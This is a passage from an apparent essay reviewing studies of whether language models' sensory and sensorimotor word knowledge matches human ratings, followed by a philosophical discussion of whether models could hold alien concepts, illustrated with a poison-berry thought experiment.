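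All of that gap came from the visual questions, of which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 60% right and the students 85%. On hearing, touch, taste and smell, the model did slightly better than the students, with 92% against 88%. Qwen-Max, which Yang and colleagues list as text-only, also got 88%. Models could answer questions about which foods are fragrant without a sense of smell, presumably because people often write about this. Models did worst on visual questions that involved turning, folding or cutting a shape, or working out the position of parts of the body. These questions require transforming something in the imagination, which a locked-in person with good imagery could do. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on still pictures with captions teaches a model the surface appearance of things but little about such transformations.

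The other task measured whether a model's vector for a sensory word was closer to a synonym than to an antonym. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, did best overall with 72%, and a version of it with visual training got 64%. But CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, did best on visual words, with 75%. Many errors had little to do with the senses. For example, models often placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", apparently because the first two are spelled alike.

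### Why the two results seem to conflict

Xu and colleagues asked how strongly people associate a word with sight, while Yang and colleagues asked for particular facts about how things look, feel or sound. A model could learn from captioned pictures that "flower" is a more visual word than "justice" and still be unable to work out what a 7 looks like when rotated.

The two studies also compared different kinds of models. The models in each of Yang and colleagues' pairs share the same original text model, so they differ mainly in their further training. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't published, and Xu and colleagues describe their own analysis as a pilot. They also mention briefly that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, to show that their findings hold for another recent model. This result weakens the case for images the most, because DeepSeek-V3 is a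 text-only model, so images don't seem to have been necessary for GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on visual features.

Images might help more if a model learned from text and images together from the start. Most of Yang and colleagues' image-trained models began as finished text models. Gemini learned from both from the start, but it still agreed with individual people less than they agreed with one another on every sensory feature. The safest conclusion is that the kind of visual training these models received made a small difference on average, and that nobody has yet isolated its effect in the largest models.

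Ciaccio and Rinaldi raise another possibility, that language already contains so much sensory information that the two are hard to separate. If so, training on images would add little on any question that people regularly discuss, and it would be unsurprising that Marjieh and co-authors found GPT-4 had no special advantage on colour.

### Information that models have but don't express

If text contains the information, a model might have learned it and still give poor ratings. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested this by further training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings from the Lancaster Norms. The training set had 11 ratings for each of 2,358 words, or 25,938 examples, and the test set had 1,572 other words.

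Before this training, the distances between words in the model's ratings barely resembled those in people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.19. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.72. On individual features, the improved model's correlation with people was above 0.8 for seven of the eleven, and its lowest was 0.56, for taste. The training supplied only numbers written as text, with no new sensory input.

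The model can't have learned much about the test words from those numbers. One test word was "shouter", and ratings of other words don't show that shouting is loud and involves the mouth. The model must already have had that information and learned from the examples how to express it on the scale. Training on Dutch ratings supports this, since it raised the correlation for English words to 0.58. It also raised the match on motor features from 0.11 to 0.35, even though the Dutch ratings covered only the senses.

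The improvement depended heavily on the type of question. Wu and colleagues trained another copy on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and its ratings hardly improved. More of the training would probably have carried over if it had given the model a general grasp of sensory experience. Yang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on some of their own questions. Its score on the others rose from 58% to 79%, but it still averaged 67% on the hardest spatial ones, compared with 91% for people. Fine-tuning seems to have been better at helping the model use what it knew about words than at teaching it to manipulate shapes.

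The original GPT-4o-mini did worst on sight, where its ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, surprisingly for a model trained on images. This may be because Wu and colleagues gave it one word at a time, whereas Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of 58 words, including some that showed how to use the scale. Even a person might be unsure what counts as a 4 when rating "apple" alone.

Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, avoided asking a model at all. They collected ratings from 378 native speakers of Mandarin on the same 11 features. Then they took vectors for 2,859 of the words from an older type of program, which learns one fixed vector per word from text, and predicted each rating with a weighted sum:

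predicted rating = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the numbers in a word's vector. The weights w and the constant b were those that made the squared errors small without making the weights large. To prevent the method from simply memorising the ratings, Chen and colleagues split the words into ten parts and predicted each part with weights from the other nine.

The correlation between predicted and actual ratings averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. For "breakfast", people rated taste 4.5, and the prediction was 3.0. For "longing", they rated sensations inside the body 4.2, and the prediction was 3.6. Distances between words in the predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those in people's ratings.

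On average, the predictions matched people's ratings about as well as two groups of people matched each other. When Chen and colleagues compared their ratings with an earlier Chinese collection that covered some of the same words, the correlation also averaged 0.62. The comparison isn't exact, since the earlier collection included only nouns and the weights came from the same ratings they were used to predict. But it suggests that some of the remaining error reflects disagreement among people rather than information missing from text. The low score for taste may also be partly an artefact, because more than 80% of the words received a taste rating below 1, which leaves few differences to rank.

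These results weaken the explanation that text contains too little about the senses. They fit the weakest standard for sharing a world model, which is that the same information can be decoded from both systems, but they don't show that a model uses the information as a person does. *The Grounding Gap* provides some evidence that models often don't. When people list the properties of abstract things, they mention feelings, social situations and bodily experiences. The study repeated two experiments of this kind with 21 models and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. Yet it also found features related to sensorimotor, emotional and social experience inside the Gemma models. The blind people who know that bananas are yellow but don't group fruit by colour are a rough human parallel.

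### What the scores can't settle

The Glasgow and Lancaster Norms were online before developers trained these models, so the models could be repeating ratings they had read. Copying would raise a model's agreement with people, so it could inflate the high scores but can't explain the low motor scores. Xu and colleagues compared some of the models' answers with other sets of human ratings, and most of the correlations were similar. Among the exceptions were Gemini's ratings of how exciting things are, which had a correlation of 0.66 with the Glasgow Norms but only 0.15 with another set. Gemini may have memorised the Glasgow Norms, although a change in the instructions could also explain the gap. The other sets were also public, so similar correlations don't rule out copying. Chen and colleagues chose simple word vectors partly to avoid this problem.

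It is also uncertain whether the "text-only" models learned from text alone in the relevant sense. GPT-3.5's developers fine-tuned it on answers written or judged by people who could see and smell. Xu and colleagues doubt that this affects their conclusions, because such training penalizes moving too far from the original model. But Wu and colleagues found that ratings of a few thousand words can transform a model's answers. Their method was different, but their results are a reason to be careful about attributing any commercial model's score to text prediction.

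The most basic limitation is that ratings record what people say about experience. A person who had lost their sense of smell could still correctly rate "rose" 4.5 out of 5 for smell. Lemon and petrol might get the same rating, although nobody would confuse the two smells. So a perfect match on all 11 features would not show that a model knows what anything smells like or could recognise the smell. The multiple-choice questions are more specific, but they too can be answered from reading. Testing recognition would require presenting the smell itself, and neither the model nor the locked-in person could take such a test.

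In the comparison of the three cases, equal outputs include equal ratings, so the gaps that Xu and colleagues found show that the models they tested did not meet premise 3. Wu and colleagues found that more text easily closes some of these gaps. Even if developers closed all of them, anyone who rejects premise 6 because the model has never smelled a rose would still have the same reason to reject it.

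### Concepts that agree until something unusual happens

All these studies treat human answers as the standard and measure how close a model comes to them. But a model might have its own concepts that divide up the world differently. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) argues that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent, with beliefs and understanding, but doesn't assume that it thinks what people think. Cappelen and Dever want to leave room for "very alien minds" whose thoughts have contents that ours lack, and they argue that tests designed for human minds are a poor way to detect such minds. They call their discussion of these contents speculative.

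Coelho Mollo and Millière give a reason to expect models to have contents that don't match human concepts, and it doesn't depend on models having minds. On their theory, what a state represents depends on what training selected it for, and a language model's training rewards different things than human life does. They therefore suggest that a model may track whatever features of the world help with prediction or reward, without grouping things as people do. This is possible even though people wrote the training text.

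A model's concept could differ from a person's without anyone noticing. Suppose a person's concept of "poison" covers whatever harms the body when swallowed, while a model's covers whatever people warn one another not to swallow. The model's concept would be useful for predicting text, since writers can only warn about what they believe is dangerous.

| Substance | Harms the body | People warn against it | Person's concept | Model's concept |
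|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arsenic | Yes | Yes | Poison | Poison |
| Bread | No | No | Not poison | Not poison |
| A deadly berry that everyone thinks is safe | Yes | No | Poison | Not poison |
| A harmless berry that everyone fears | No | Yes | Not poison | Poison |

The two concepts of "poisonous" match on arsenic, bread and nearly everything else people write about, so a thousand ordinary questions, or a rating scale for how poisonous things are, wouldn't tell them apart. A researcher could tell them apart by describing an island where everyone recommends a certain berry, unaware that it is slowly destroying their livers, and asking whether the berry is poisonous.

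A good chatbot would almost certainly answer yes, and the model in the three cases must do so if the locked-in person would. But the right answer doesn't prove that the model has the person's concept. It might have one state for things people warn against and another for things that cause illness, and combine them to answer unusual questions. To find out, researchers would have to look inside the model, as they did with Othello-GPT. They could find a state that becomes active for arsenic and bleach, then check whether it also becomes active for the deadly berry or for the feared one. A probe trained only on ordinary substances couldn't distinguish the two concepts, because both predict the same labels for those substances.

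The researchers could then artificially activate the state while the model continues a story in which someone eats bread. If the model writes that the person falls ill even though nobody suspected the bread, the state works like a concept of harm. If it writes that the neighbours are horrified but the person feels fine, the state works like a concept of warnings. If the result is mixed, neither description would fit the state well.

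An externalist would object that this experiment doesn't settle what the model's word means. Burge's patient was wrong about where arthritis can occur, but his word still meant arthritis. A model that called the deadly berry safe might likewise be making a mistake about poison, especially if it accepted correction. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever use externalism to explain how people and AI systems could understand each other, but add that existing theories of meaning are too human-centred. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they go further, arguing that what fixes the meaning of an AI system's states will differ to some extent from what fixes the meaning of ours. If so, a model's willingness to accept correction might not bear on what its words mean in the way a patient's does.

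Two native speakers may also disagree about unusual cases, such as whether a virus is alive or a hot dog is a sandwich, without either having an alien concept. A model's answers would be evidence of an alien concept only if they differed systematically from people's answers, and by more than people's answers differ from one another's. Xu and colleagues' comparison of individuals used disagreement between people as a baseline in this way, though only for ratings.

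Some of a model's concepts might have no matching word. For example, training could produce a state that groups together the things people mention when they are about to change the subject, because this would help the model predict text. Studies that begin with human categories are unlikely to find such a state. The ratings cover features that psychologists chose, and *The Grounding Gap* looked inside models for dimensions already known from research on people. To discover such a concept, researchers would have to start from the model's own states and work out what each one responds to and does. Describing one may take a paragraph.
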